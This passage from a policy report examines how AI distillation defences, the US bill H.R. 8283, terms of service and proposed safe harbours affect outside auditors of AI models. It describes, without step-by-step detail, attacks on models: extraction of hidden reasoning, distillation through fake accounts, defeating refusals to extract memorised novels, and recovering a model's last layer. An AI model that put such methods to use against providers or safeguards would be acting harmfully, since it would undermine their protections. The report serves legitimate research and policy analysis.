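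OpenAI published its own account, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, on November 20. O'Shei reports that attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures come from OpenAI's internal tests, so they measure resistance only to the attacks the company thought to include.

### What a 0.1% error rate means for a million requests

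According to Xu, Anthropic's classifier has a false positive rate below 0.1%. In a million legitimate requests, that could be up to 1,000 mistakes.

As with a membership test, the reliability of a flag depends on how common the real cases are. Suppose the classifier catches 95% of distillation requests and wrongly flags the full 0.1% of legitimate ones:

| Distillation requests alongside a million legitimate ones | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
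|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 1,000 | 49% |
| 100 | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |

If the defences deter distillers, innocent users will make up a growing share of those stopped. A provider that bans accounts automatically would need to allow for this, although it can also review an account's whole history before deciding.

The average also hides differences between customers. A provider could truthfully advertise a rate below 0.1% while blocking a tenth of all audit traffic. Suppose auditors send 1,000 of the million legitimate requests, and the classifier wrongly flags 10% of theirs but only 0.09% of everyone else's. It would flag 100 requests from auditors and about 899 from other customers, for a total of about 999, or just under 0.1%.

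Auditors have good reason to expect an above-average rate. In February, Anthropic named three hallmarks of a distillation attack: a huge volume of requests in a few areas, highly repetitive structures, and content that is valuable for training a model. An audit can easily have all three. Testers need many similar questions to get a reliable estimate, and they often concentrate on coding or software tool use because those abilities carry the greatest risks. Microsoft's researchers sent each model 21,716 questions for their study of encrypted chatbot traffic, whereas the fake accounts in Anthropic's February report averaged just under 700 exchanges each.

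The content of researchers' requests may also look suspicious. Anthropic built its detectors to flag requests that draw out a model's reasoning, but a safety tester may ask a model to explain its steps to compare the explanation with what the model did. DeepSeek's alleged campaign used Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria, which academics also do when they have too many answers to mark by hand. The campaign also included questions about dissidents and party leaders, which researchers studying political censorship would ask too.

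Several sound research methods resemble the behaviour of a fraud network. Testing for shared prompt caches requires at least two accounts, and researchers auditing unofficial resellers have to send questions through the proxies that Anthropic is trying to shut down. In February, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters had used them most. Many honest outsiders also get access through these routes.

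Even at the advertised maximum rate, about ten requests in a study of 10,000 would be wrongly blocked. Losing ten at random would hardly affect the result, but the blocked requests are likely to be the ones about reasoning, so an auditor who leaves them out will not have tested the set of questions she designed. She will also have paid for them, and if the provider mistakes them for repeated attempts at extraction, it may tighten the limits on her account before the study is finished.

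### Preserved thinking and the limits on editing a conversation

The restriction that affects experiments most directly is what Anthropic calls preserved thinking. When Claude reasons before answering, the API returns the reasoning in an encrypted "thinking block". The customer can't read the block but sends it back with the next message so that the model can build on its earlier reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks that everything before the block is unchanged, including the earlier messages, the hidden instructions and the list of tools the model may use. If anything differs, the request fails. Customers can instead choose to have the affected blocks removed, so the model answers without that reasoning.

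The rule first applied to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, for Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. On the newer Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it covers every API account. Anthropic introduced the limits because distillers edit conversations. It acknowledges that such edits also have legitimate uses, such as shortening a long conversation to save money, and offers alternatives for some of them.

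Auditors edit conversations to find out what caused an answer. In a test for racial bias, for example, a chatbot might discuss a loan with a customer over five messages. The auditor changes only the customer's name in the first message and compares the final decisions. She wants to keep the model's earlier reasoning fixed so that any difference must come from the name, but the new rule prevents this. If the API removes the reasoning from the edited conversation, the two versions differ in both the name and the reasoning, and she can't tell which difference changed the decision.

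She has two workarounds. She can remove the reasoning from both versions, which makes the comparison fair again but tests the model under conditions that most customers never experience. Or she can change the name and let the model answer every message again. This is closer to real use, but the later messages will also vary by chance, which makes the result less precise, and she will have to pay to run each version many times.

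Repeating someone else's experiment is harder. On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, a thinking block works only in the account that created it or in a linked account. A second research group could read the first group's published conversation but could not continue it with the original reasoning in place. Anthropic also cites privacy, because the reasoning may contain personal information that people can't see when they check a transcript before sharing it. On models where the rule covers only new accounts, two groups running the same code could also get different results because only one of them signed up before August 31.

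These limits are visible to users, unlike the June safeguard. Anthropic's developer documentation explains which changes cause an error, and the API's response lists any reasoning it left out. An auditor can report these omissions with her results. According to O'Shei, OpenAI has adopted a similar rule, under which the API automatically drops the reasoning that came after any earlier message a user edits.

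## The US bill that defines a model extraction attack

On April 15, 2026, two Republican congressmen, Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, after US AI companies accused Chinese competitors of copying their models through fake accounts. Under the bill, the government would publicly list foreigners who carry out a "model extraction attack" and could freeze their assets. The bill defines such an attack broadly enough to include some research by people who use their real names and have no product to sell.

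### What the definition covers

The bill protects "closed-source" models with American owners. The owner of such a model keeps the weights or other key technical information private, sets terms of use, and gives access only through an API or another interface it controls. The bill does not cover models that anyone can download, such as Llama.

To count as an attack, the extraction of a model's capabilities must be unauthorised, and its purpose must be "to replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The querying must also meet at least one of these conditions:

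- It gets around technical, contractual or other access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions.
- It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
- It breaks terms of use that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs or interactions to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model.

The definition joins its conditions with "or", so breaking a provider's terms is enough, even for a customer who signs up honestly and pays in full. It also sets no minimum scale, so 500 questions from a single account could meet it.

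The bill doesn't define "capabilities". Engineers normally use the word for what a model can do, such as writing code. But the bill's opening statement of principles lists weights and architectures as examples of capabilities, so the definition of a model extraction attack may cover recovering a model's internal numbers as well as distillation.

Officials could infer a user's purpose from "the totality of circumstances". The bill lists the volume, structure, pattern, coordination and timing of the queries, their concentration on specific capabilities, the coordinated use of several accounts, and any match with another model's development timeline. Anthropic looks for much the same signs when it tries to detect distillation, and audits often show them too. The list contains nothing that would count in a researcher's favour, such as a published study plan or advance notice to the provider,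 but it is open-ended, so officials could consider such evidence.

Model training is not an attack if it complies with the provider's terms, has the owner's express permission or falls "within a permitted exception". The bill does not specify who may permit an exception. Apart from such exceptions, the provider decides what is allowed and could change which research the federal definition covers by rewriting its terms, so an auditor might need the consent of the company she is auditing.

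The bill also targets foreign businesses that knowingly sell banned users access to American models. A service does not count as one of these businesses merely because it disguises people's locations so that they can speak freely online. The bill has no comparable exception for researchers.

### Who can become an "entity of concern"

Listing and sanctions apply to an "entity of concern", which must be a foreign person or organisation. The term covers anyone located in China or Russia, any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent there, and anyone acting under such a company's direction. The government could add certain other countries from an existing export-control list.

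A foreign person in any other country also becomes an entity of concern by conducting or attempting a model extraction attack on an American-owned closed model. A researcher in Norway or Canada with no connection to China could therefore qualify just by running an experiment that counts as such an attack, although an American who ran the same experiment could not.

### What the committee changed

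The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0 on April 22, a week after its introduction, according to the committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). The committee adopted one amendment by voice vote.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to H.R. 8283* (2026) moved the remaining duties of the State Department to the Commerce Department:

| Provision | As introduced | As the committee reported it |
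|---|---|---|
| First assessment of who has carried out attacks | State | Commerce |
| Public list of attackers | State | Commerce |
| Designation of further countries of concern | State | Commerce |
| Sanctions | President, acting through the Secretary of State | President |
| Definition of a model extraction attack | Three alternative conditions | Unchanged |

In June, Huizenga proposed adding the bill to the annual defence bill. His proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), incorporated the committee's changes and kept the definition word for word. The unanimous vote shows broad support for acting against Chinese copying, but the committee did not try to separate copying from research.

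### Three situations under the bill

No court or agency has interpreted the definition, so the answers below are only a reading of the text.

| Situation | Does it train or copy a model? | Does the provider permit it? | Is it an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team recovers a model's last layer with permission | It copies one layer | Yes | No |
| A researcher extracts a novel to show that the model memorised it | No | No | No |
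| A European academic trains a small model on a provider's answers to study how to detect copying | Yes | No, the terms forbid it | Yes |

Carlini's team had OpenAI's permission to recover layers from its models, so the work was authorised. Without permission, it would be less clear whether the work met the bill's definition. Copying a layer replicates part of a model, but a team that does it only to prove a leak is not obviously building "another AI model".

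A researcher who extracts a novel as evidence falls outside the definition because she isn't developing a model. She might have to defeat safeguards, as Ahmed's team did with Claude and GPT-4.1, and she might break the provider's terms, but neither matters under the bill without the required purpose. Her main risk is that officials infer the wrong purpose from thousands of similar prompts. That risk would be greater for a European publisher that was building its own chatbot while collecting evidence for a lawsuit.

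The European academic trains another model, which the provider's terms specifically forbid. Under the definition, it doesn't matter why she trains it, that she uses her own name, or that she plans to publish. She is also a foreign person, so the experiment makes her an entity of concern.

If the provider's contract forbade only the training of *competing* models, she could argue that her small research model was not a competitor. Because contracts differ, two academics could run the same experiment on models from different companies and only one would meet the bill's definition of an attacker.

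In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, Maldonado objects to this reliance on terms of service because they are private contracts that vary between companies, change often and may forbid conduct that poses little security risk. She would instead require both intentional account fraud and systematic efforts to extract a model's capabilities. This would exclude the European academic but still cover someone running thousands of fake accounts.

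### What would happen to a listed attacker

Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, Commerce and other agencies would have to identify the entities of concern that had carried out attacks. Commerce would then publish their names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List", where they could remain for up to five years.

A committee of agencies would also vote on adding attackers to the Entity List, which restricts US exports to the organisations named on it. Read literally, the bill requires this vote only for attackers identified after the first assessment is complete, so companies named in that assessment might not face one. This may be a drafting mistake, and the government already has other ways to add those companies to the list.

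The President could also block an attacker's property in the United States and prohibit transactions involving it under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis of many US sanctions. Anyone who violated those sanctions would face IEEPA's civil and criminal penalties. The bill does not make extracting a model a separate crime, so the academic could not go to prison under it for her experiment. But if the President sanctioned her, American banks and cloud companies could no longer do business with her.

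Commerce seems very unlikely to list an academic. Sanctions are optional, and the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) expects the bill to affect "very few additional people and entities". It estimates that the bill would cost $35 million through 2031, including pay for five full-time employees. But a university lawyer reviewing a proposed study has to consider what the law would allow as well as what officials would probably do, so the bill could discourage research even if no academic were ever listed.

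The evidence behind a listing could be hard to check. Maldonado expects the government to rely on AI companies' disclosures without independent verification, and wants it to publish a summary of the evidence against each entity. The bill bars Commerce from publishing a company's confidential information without permission, and sets out no procedure for contesting a listing. If a provider wrongly accuses someone of copying its model, that person might never see the records behind the accusation.

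### The White House memorandum and the case for sanctions

The day after the committee's vote, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, on "adversarial distillation". Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes the memorandum's claim that foreign entities, based mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". The administration promised to share information with US AI companies, help them coordinate their defences and develop best practices. It would also "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

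The memorandum's commitments concern industrial-scale distillation, which makes it narrower than the bill in one respect that matters to researchers. According to *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo from the think tank IAPS, NSTM-4 also recognises legitimate uses of distillation, including in developing open models. IAPS criticises NSTM-4 because it does not specify how to punish offenders or address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.

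Supporters of the bill argue that technical defences alone can't stop the copying. According to Just Security, Chinese laboratories gain a great deal from distillation and lose almost nothing when a provider closes their accounts, so only a government can impose penalties severe enough to deter them. Because the bill leaves sanctions to the President's discretion, he can also bargain by offering to withhold them if the copying stops.

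*H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (FDD Action, 2026), an advocacy group's endorsement of the bill, stresses that distillation helps Chinese developers get around US export controls on chips. Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee on China, makes a similar argument in *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft*. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) argues that slowing developers who copy US models would also give US developers more time to make their own models safe.

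The assessment may be the most useful part of the bill for outsiders. Just Security acknowledges that the AI companies' disclosures don't show how important distillation was to any particular Chinese laboratory, which a government investigation could find out. The report to Congress would be unclassified but could have a classified annex, so the public might see only the conclusion.

FDD Action also says that the bill protects legitimate research. The bill protects research that the model's owner has approved, but it does not protect the European academic's work on detecting copies, even though that work would help the companies the bill is meant to protect.

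### Safe harbours and proposals to go further

Maldonado wants Congress to pass the bill with explicit safe harbours for open-source development, academic research and legitimate security testing. In an earlier article, *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, Maldonado warned that a careless law could "inadvertently criminalize standard academic benchmarking". Ordinary benchmarking seems safe under the current text, since measuring a model does not train or improve another one. A group that used the model's answers to improve its own model would be at greater legal risk.

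An exemption for research would need limits, because a company could describe almost any copying as a study. Maldonado's narrower definition would avoid part of this problem, since officials could check for fake identities before considering whether the work was really research. But it would not cover a company that copied a model on a large scale through honestly registered accounts.

One amendment proposed by IAPS would toughen the bill by treating every identified entity of concern as having taken part in significant trade secret theft, which would help make sanctions available under another law. Unless the definition changes, this would apply to the European academic as well as to a company that made millions of queries. The finding of theft would also be automatic, even though LawAI considers a trade secret claim very unlikely to succeed.

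Businesses have different objections. Just Security reports that industry groups worry about the work that screening customers would create, particularly for cloud companies. Full sanctions on a Chinese laboratory could also cause problems for American firms that have built products on its open models.

### Guidance from NIST and sharing between competitors

A second House bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, is milder. It would direct NIST to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). Its sponsors are Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat.

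NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the sharing common among developers of open models. It could include scale or fraud in that definition, but voluntary guidance would not change the wording of H.R. 8283. The bill's "entities of concern" are people and organisations based in the four countries or working under the direction of a company there. A European academic would not qualify automatically, but NIST's director could designate specific individuals and organisations.

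Another proposal would make it easier for AI companies to warn one another. They already exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum, but Just Security cites an April report that they shared little about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed. In 2014, US authorities addressed a similar worry about sharing cybersecurity information by stating that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing.

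*The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, describes a bill that would give companies a defence against antitrust claims when they cooperate in good faith against specified AI security risks, including distillation. Companies would have to prove that they qualify and notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action. Price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts would remain illegal. Republicans and Democrats in both chambers sponsor the bill, and Google supports it.

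Shared warnings would make it harder for a distiller to move from one provider to the next, as Zhipu's staff allegedly did, but they would also spread mistakes. Suppose each of three providers independently has a 1% chance of wrongly suspecting an auditor during a study. If each acts only on its own suspicions, she has a 1% chance of losing access to any given provider. If all three act on every warning, her chance of losing access to all of them at once is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. The summary from Schiff's office describes safeguards for competition but mentions none for customers whom a company wrongly suspects.

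### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

None of the three bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. H.R. 8283 had cleared its committee but apparently not the full House. Huizenga's attempt to attach it to the defence bill seems to have failed in the House. Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026) reported in July that the House had passed its version of the bill, and the only amendment listed under his name in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* concerns the AUKUS defence pact.

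H.R. 8283 could still become law through the defence bill. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* that the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own version of the defence bill by mid-October. Congress often adds provisions when it reconciles the House and Senate versions. On November 15, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass H.R. 8283.

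NSTM-4 took effect without Congress, but little of the accountability it promised had followed by autumn. In July, a senior official accused Moonshot AI of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build its Kimi K3 model (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). By mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese developer of open models on the Entity List over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

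The antitrust proposal dates from July and the NIST bill from October, and neither appears to have reached a vote. For now, whether a researcher can train a model on a provider's answers depends mainly on the provider's terms and existing computer-misuse and copyright law.

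## Terms of service and the proposal for a research safe harbour

Most of the rules for outside testing of AI services come from the terms of service that customers accept when they open an account. These terms ban several methods auditors use and make few exceptions. Since 2024, a group of researchers has asked AI companies to promise not to sue people who test models in good faith or to close their accounts.

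### What the contracts forbid

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT, forbid users from reverse engineering its models, bypassing safety measures or using its output to develop competing models. They also forbid extracting output "automatically or programmatically". Read literally, this would bar an auditor from using a script to save a few hundred answers. A separate agreement covers the API, and its May 2025 version includes "model extraction or stealing attacks" in the definition of reverse engineering.

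The API agreement has two exceptions to the ban on competing models. Customers may fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its service, and they may build tools that classify or organise data, as long as they keep the tools private. A researcher could therefore train a classifier on answers from OpenAI's models, but if it competed with an OpenAI product, she couldn't release it for others to check.

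Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers from training competing models without the company's express approval, reverse engineering or duplicating the service, or helping others do so. In 2025, Google's terms for the Gemini API also prohibited competing models and attempts to extract the underlying data or weights.

None of these clauses mentions research. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* and Anthropic's consumer terms lift the ban on reverse engineering where local law doesn't allow one, which may help researchers in some places. According to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), the Canadian company Cohere had a more generous usage policy. It allowed deliberate attacks on Cohere's API if testers immediately reported any harmful output and used that output only to document the results.

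### What a tester risks

The most immediate risk is losing the account. Anthropic can suspend a business customer if it reasonably believes the customer has broken its rules. It promises to make reasonable efforts to give notice but accepts no liability for any resulting loss, including lost data. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users appeal to its support team. For a university group, a suspension may also halt every other project that uses the account.

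Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers whom OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' identities. These cases show that suspensions happen, but not how often. One case is public. Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, helped show that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", and Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. The lost subscriptions can add up to hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account is difficult because Midjourney also blocks credit cards and email addresses.

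A provider could also sue for breach of contract, though the sums may be small. Anthropic's commercial terms generally limit what either side can owe the other to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Ahmed's team spent $119.97 producing a Harry Potter novel with Claude. A customer with no other spending that year would owe Anthropic at most about that much, unless outsiders also made claims, for instance because she had published their personal details. OpenAI's 2025 agreement has a similar limit but lifts it for "willful misconduct". A researcher who had read the ban on extraction and went ahead anyway would struggle to argue that the breach was accidental.

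Computer-misuse law carries heavier penalties. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 allows lawsuits and criminal charges against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. The Supreme Court ruled in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people don't exceed their access merely by misusing information they were entitled to obtain. An auditor who opened an account honestly therefore seems fairly safe from CFAA claims, but one who opens another account after a ban is in a weaker position.

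In 2022, the Department of Justice said that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it may not cover research such as a study of racial bias in a chatbot. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting software flaws, said that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

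Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. It is unclear whether a chatbot's refusal to recite a novel is such a measure. If it is, a researcher who overcomes the refusal could be breaking the law, even if they only want to show that the model memorised the book. Wilful violations for profit can be crimes.

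The US Copyright Office reviews requests for exemptions from section 1201 every three years, and security researchers already have one. A 2023 petition requested another for research on bias in generative AI, and the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee urged the Office to include AI safety. In October 2024, the Office recommended against an exemption for AI research, and the Librarian of Congress agreed. The Office reasoned that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. On this reasoning, section 1201 may be less of a danger than researchers feared, but the decision does not protect them if a company sues under it.

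### What seven developers offered in 2024

Longpre's team of 23, most of them academics, compared the policies of seven AI developers in early 2024:

| Developer | Protection for researchers | Some explanation when it blocked a request | Appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and academic research on model safety | No | Yes |
| Google | None | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Security research, with Anthropic judging good faith | No | No |
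| Inflection | None | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Security research, with Meta judging good faith | No | No |
| Midjourney | None | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Permission to attack the API, but no promise not to sue | No | No |

OpenAI extended its protection to academic safety research after reading a draft of the proposal, although Longpre and colleagues still found the wording ambiguous. Meta's protection covered attacks that extract training data from its Llama 2 model. But Meta and Anthropic each reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a tester had acted in good faith, so either company could withdraw protection after seeing a finding it disliked.

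The comparison of policies is better supported than the account of their effects. For the latter, Longpre and colleagues drew on informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues. Some people had chosen to study harmless prompts instead of dangerous ones, or had shared findings only with close contacts. As the team acknowledges, this sample leaves out people who were deterred altogether by the terms, so nobody can tell from it how much research never took place.

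### A promise not to sue and a promise not to suspend

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two voluntary commitments. One is a legal safe harbour, under which a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its published rules for reporting flaws. It would treat their work as authorised under the CFAA, make no claims under section 1201 and waive any conflicting terms of service for that research. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith. The company could not be the only judge of whether researchers acted in good faith.

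A company's waiver would protect researchers only against civil claims by that company. A prosecutor could still bring charges, so the team wanted governments to issue their own guidance or pass laws. A waiver might also matter under H.R. 8283, which does not count training on a model's answers as an attack if the owner expressly permits it.

A company that promises not to sue a researcher can still suspend her account, so the proposal includes a technical safe harbour. The company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, offer an independently reviewed appeal, and reinstate researchers it had suspended by mistake. It would also promise not to restrict a study because the results might hurt its business.

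In return, researchers would have to test only the systems covered by the rules, avoid harming users, report flaws promptly and keep the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across other people's confidential data, they would have to stop testing, report it immediately and delete all copies.

That last rule suits a hospital database left open by mistake but not a study of memorised text. Nasr's team could estimate how much ChatGPT had memorised only because it collected more than 10,000 passages, some of which contained personal information. Read literally, the rule would have required the team to stop at the first email signature. Anthropic's disclosure policy has a similar problem, since CyberScoop reports that it limits testers to what is "minimally required" to show that a flaw exists. One leaked phone number is enough for that, but measuring how often a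 model leaks takes many more. For such research, the rules would need to allow a set number of queries and secure storage of the results.

### Who could vouch for a researcher

Companies can't easily tell a researcher's requests from a copier's, so Longpre and colleagues proposed asking trusted institutions to help. In one version, universities and nonprofits would decide who gets access. Each institution would have its own API keys, the codes that identify a customer's requests, and would be responsible for any misuse. They proposed starting with the partners of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government programme that gives researchers computing power and other resources. The University of Michigan had already acted as an intermediary for research on data from Meta's social networks.

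The other version relies on an appeal after a suspension. Researchers would register a study in advance, giving their names, institution, API key, timetable and any sensitive topics. If the company's systems flagged the account, its staff would check whether the institution was on an agreed list, whether the flagged requests fitted the plan and whether the researcher had broken the disclosure rules. If the company suspended the account anyway, an impartial reviewer would ideally hear the appeal within a fixed time, such as 30 days. The company could also ask the head of the researcher's department to confirm that the institution supported the work.

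Either version would be difficult for people without an institutional affiliation, such as a novelist checking whether a model had memorised her book. Longpre and colleagues also warn that a company could choose only a few partners or leave out its critics.

Both versions also reveal to the provider which requests come from researchers. That does no harm if the researcher is measuring how much text a fixed model has memorised. But an auditor checking whether a company secretly serves a cheaper model needs to look like any other customer, because the company could send the genuine model's answers to registered keys. The auditor could ask the same questions from a registered account and an ordinary one and compare the answers, but only if the safe harbour also covered the ordinary account. An independent body could keep that account's registration confidential until the company flagged the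 account.

### Whether copiers would claim the protection

The obvious objection to a safe harbour is that a company copying a model could call its work research. This objection has some weight, because Anthropic said in February 2026 that fraudsters had made particular use of educational accounts and security research programmes.

Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour would depend on what people did rather than what they called themselves. Someone who hid the findings or used them to build a product would break the rules and could still be sued. Current terms of service also deter honest researchers from studying weaknesses that criminals can exploit anyway.

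This is a good answer for the legal safe harbour, because a copier who had never reported a flaw would have trouble persuading a court that he had been looking for one. It works less well for the technical safe harbour, because by the time anyone reviews the account, the copier already has the model's answers. A lawsuit may also be of little use against a company in another country. Longpre and colleagues concede that the proposal needs to engage more with counterarguments and needs more evidence about the risk of misuse.

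Limiting the number of requests would reduce that risk. A cap of 25,000 requests per model would have allowed Microsoft's study of encrypted chatbot traffic, which sent 21,716 questions to each model. Someone trying to copy a model under the same cap would get a sixth as many exchanges as the smallest campaign Anthropic reported in February, which had 150,000. They could register several fake studies, but would then need several institutions to vouch for them. A cap wouldn't stop attacks that need few requests, and larger studies would need separate approval.

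### What companies and the EU have adopted

In July 2023, many leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. By February 2025, Stanford HAI had judged their follow-through uneven. More than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter supporting the safe harbour, but no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by a larger group of 34 authors, then proposed a system for reporting flaws in AI systems. Longpre and Appel (2025) summarise its proposals in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Researchers would submit a standard report describing the system, the flaw, how to reproduce it and which policy it violates. Because a model's answers vary, the report should also say how often the bad output appears. A central body would pass reports to every affected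 company. The FLARE-AI platform now does part of this job.

The paper also recommends that companies pay for reports of safety flaws as well as security flaws, let people report anonymously, and adopt legal wording that protects good-faith testers. Many companies offered only an email address for reports, which doesn't let a researcher stay anonymous while helping reproduce a flaw.

In January 2026, HackerOne turned the legal part of the proposal into a standard commitment, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to sue over it, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if others bring claims against them. Under the safe harbor, a company should not decide alone what counts as good faith or withdraw the protection retroactively.

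The commitment has two gaps. Adopting it doesn't change which systems a company's programme covers, so a company could display the safe harbour badge while leaving out its main model. And none of the promises HackerOne announced would prevent a company from closing a researcher's account. The announcement lists Anthropic as a HackerOne customer but doesn't say that it has adopted the new safe harbour. CyberScoop reported at the time that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control over their own research programmes.

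The European Union has gone further for some kinds of testing. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most advanced models who sign its safety chapter must have independent outside evaluators test those models. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, lists two exemptions, one for models shown to be "similarly safe" to one that already complies and one for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator.

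For models already on the market, the same chapter comes close to Longpre's proposal. Signatories agree to give enough independent evaluators free access, and not to retaliate against them legally or technically for their tests or findings. The evaluators must meet conditions, such as not misusing users' data and following the company's disclosure procedure. But companies select the evaluators, using criteria they must publish. The chapter also concerns large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons, so it would probably not protect a customer testing for shared caches or an author looking for her book.

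### Four routes to permission

Someone who wants to test a commercial model with permission has four main routes:

| Route | Who can take part | Who decides what to test | Main drawback for an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open testing under published rules | Anyone who follows the rules | The tester | The provider may still close the account |
| Researcher access programme | Applicants the provider accepts | The tester, within an approved plan | The provider can turn away critics |
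| Bug bounty | Usually anyone | The tester, within the programme's scope | Many flaws are out of scope |
| Contracted evaluation | People the provider hires | Largely the provider | The tester depends on the provider |

Access programmes may offer free credits or deeper access to a model. But Longpre and colleagues report that applicants often hear nothing after a rejection, and that knowing someone at OpenAI seemed to help. Carlini's team, which had OpenAI's permission to extract part of its models, included an OpenAI employee.

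Bug bounties pay people for reporting flaws. Longpre and Appel say that these programmes often cover only security, which may leave out biased or dangerous answers. Extraction can be in scope, as it was in Meta's programme for Llama 2. Google's criteria of October 2023 covered recovering a confidential model's exact architecture or weights, or sensitive, non-public training data such as a stranger's medical records. They excluded inexact copies of a model and public text such as a published novel.

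Contracted evaluators may see a model before its release, but the company decides what work to commission. OpenAI chooses the members of its red-team network, a group of outside experts who look for weaknesses, and assigns their work. CyberScoop reports that some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year, which is enough time to advise on a risk but not to run a large independent study.

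Open testing is the only one of the four that would suit the novelist, because she has no institution supporting her and wants to find text that a bounty may treat as public. The rules would have to cover copyright research as well as security. In 2024, some companies' terms discouraged such research. Midjourney threatened to "come find" users who knowingly infringed copyright and cost it money, and Meta's licence for Llama 2 ended a user's access if the model's outputs became part of an intellectual property lawsuit.

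## Deciding what to publish

A provider can give researchers permission to run a test, but the researchers still have to decide how much of the result to publish. Once they publish an explanation of how the service leaks, everyone can read it, not just the provider.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what determines whether publishing a method prevents more harm than it causes. The paper followed a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 but released only in stages, because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Critics also drew on software security, arguing that attackers would build such models anyway and that defenders needed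 to study them. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that holding the model back was futile.

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would find the method without the paper and whether they could use it after reading the paper. It most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a method but not to discover it. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a method. Twenty could discover it themselves and 880 couldn't follow the paper, so publication helps the other 100. If the researchers also release ready-to-run code that 600 of the 880 can operate, publication helps 700.

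Researchers often justify publishing by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because every group could use it. They suggest asking what decision one would want the whole field to make. Still, the fact that a second group found the attack on the last layer of OpenAI's models is evidence that attackers could have found it too.

Publication does little to help defenders who already know about a problem or can do nothing about it. It helps them most when an effective fix exists and spreads easily. This is often true of software, because a programmer can write a patch within weeks and the internet delivers it automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only simple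 and complete remedy he knew of was to give up master keys, which owners would have had to do building by building.

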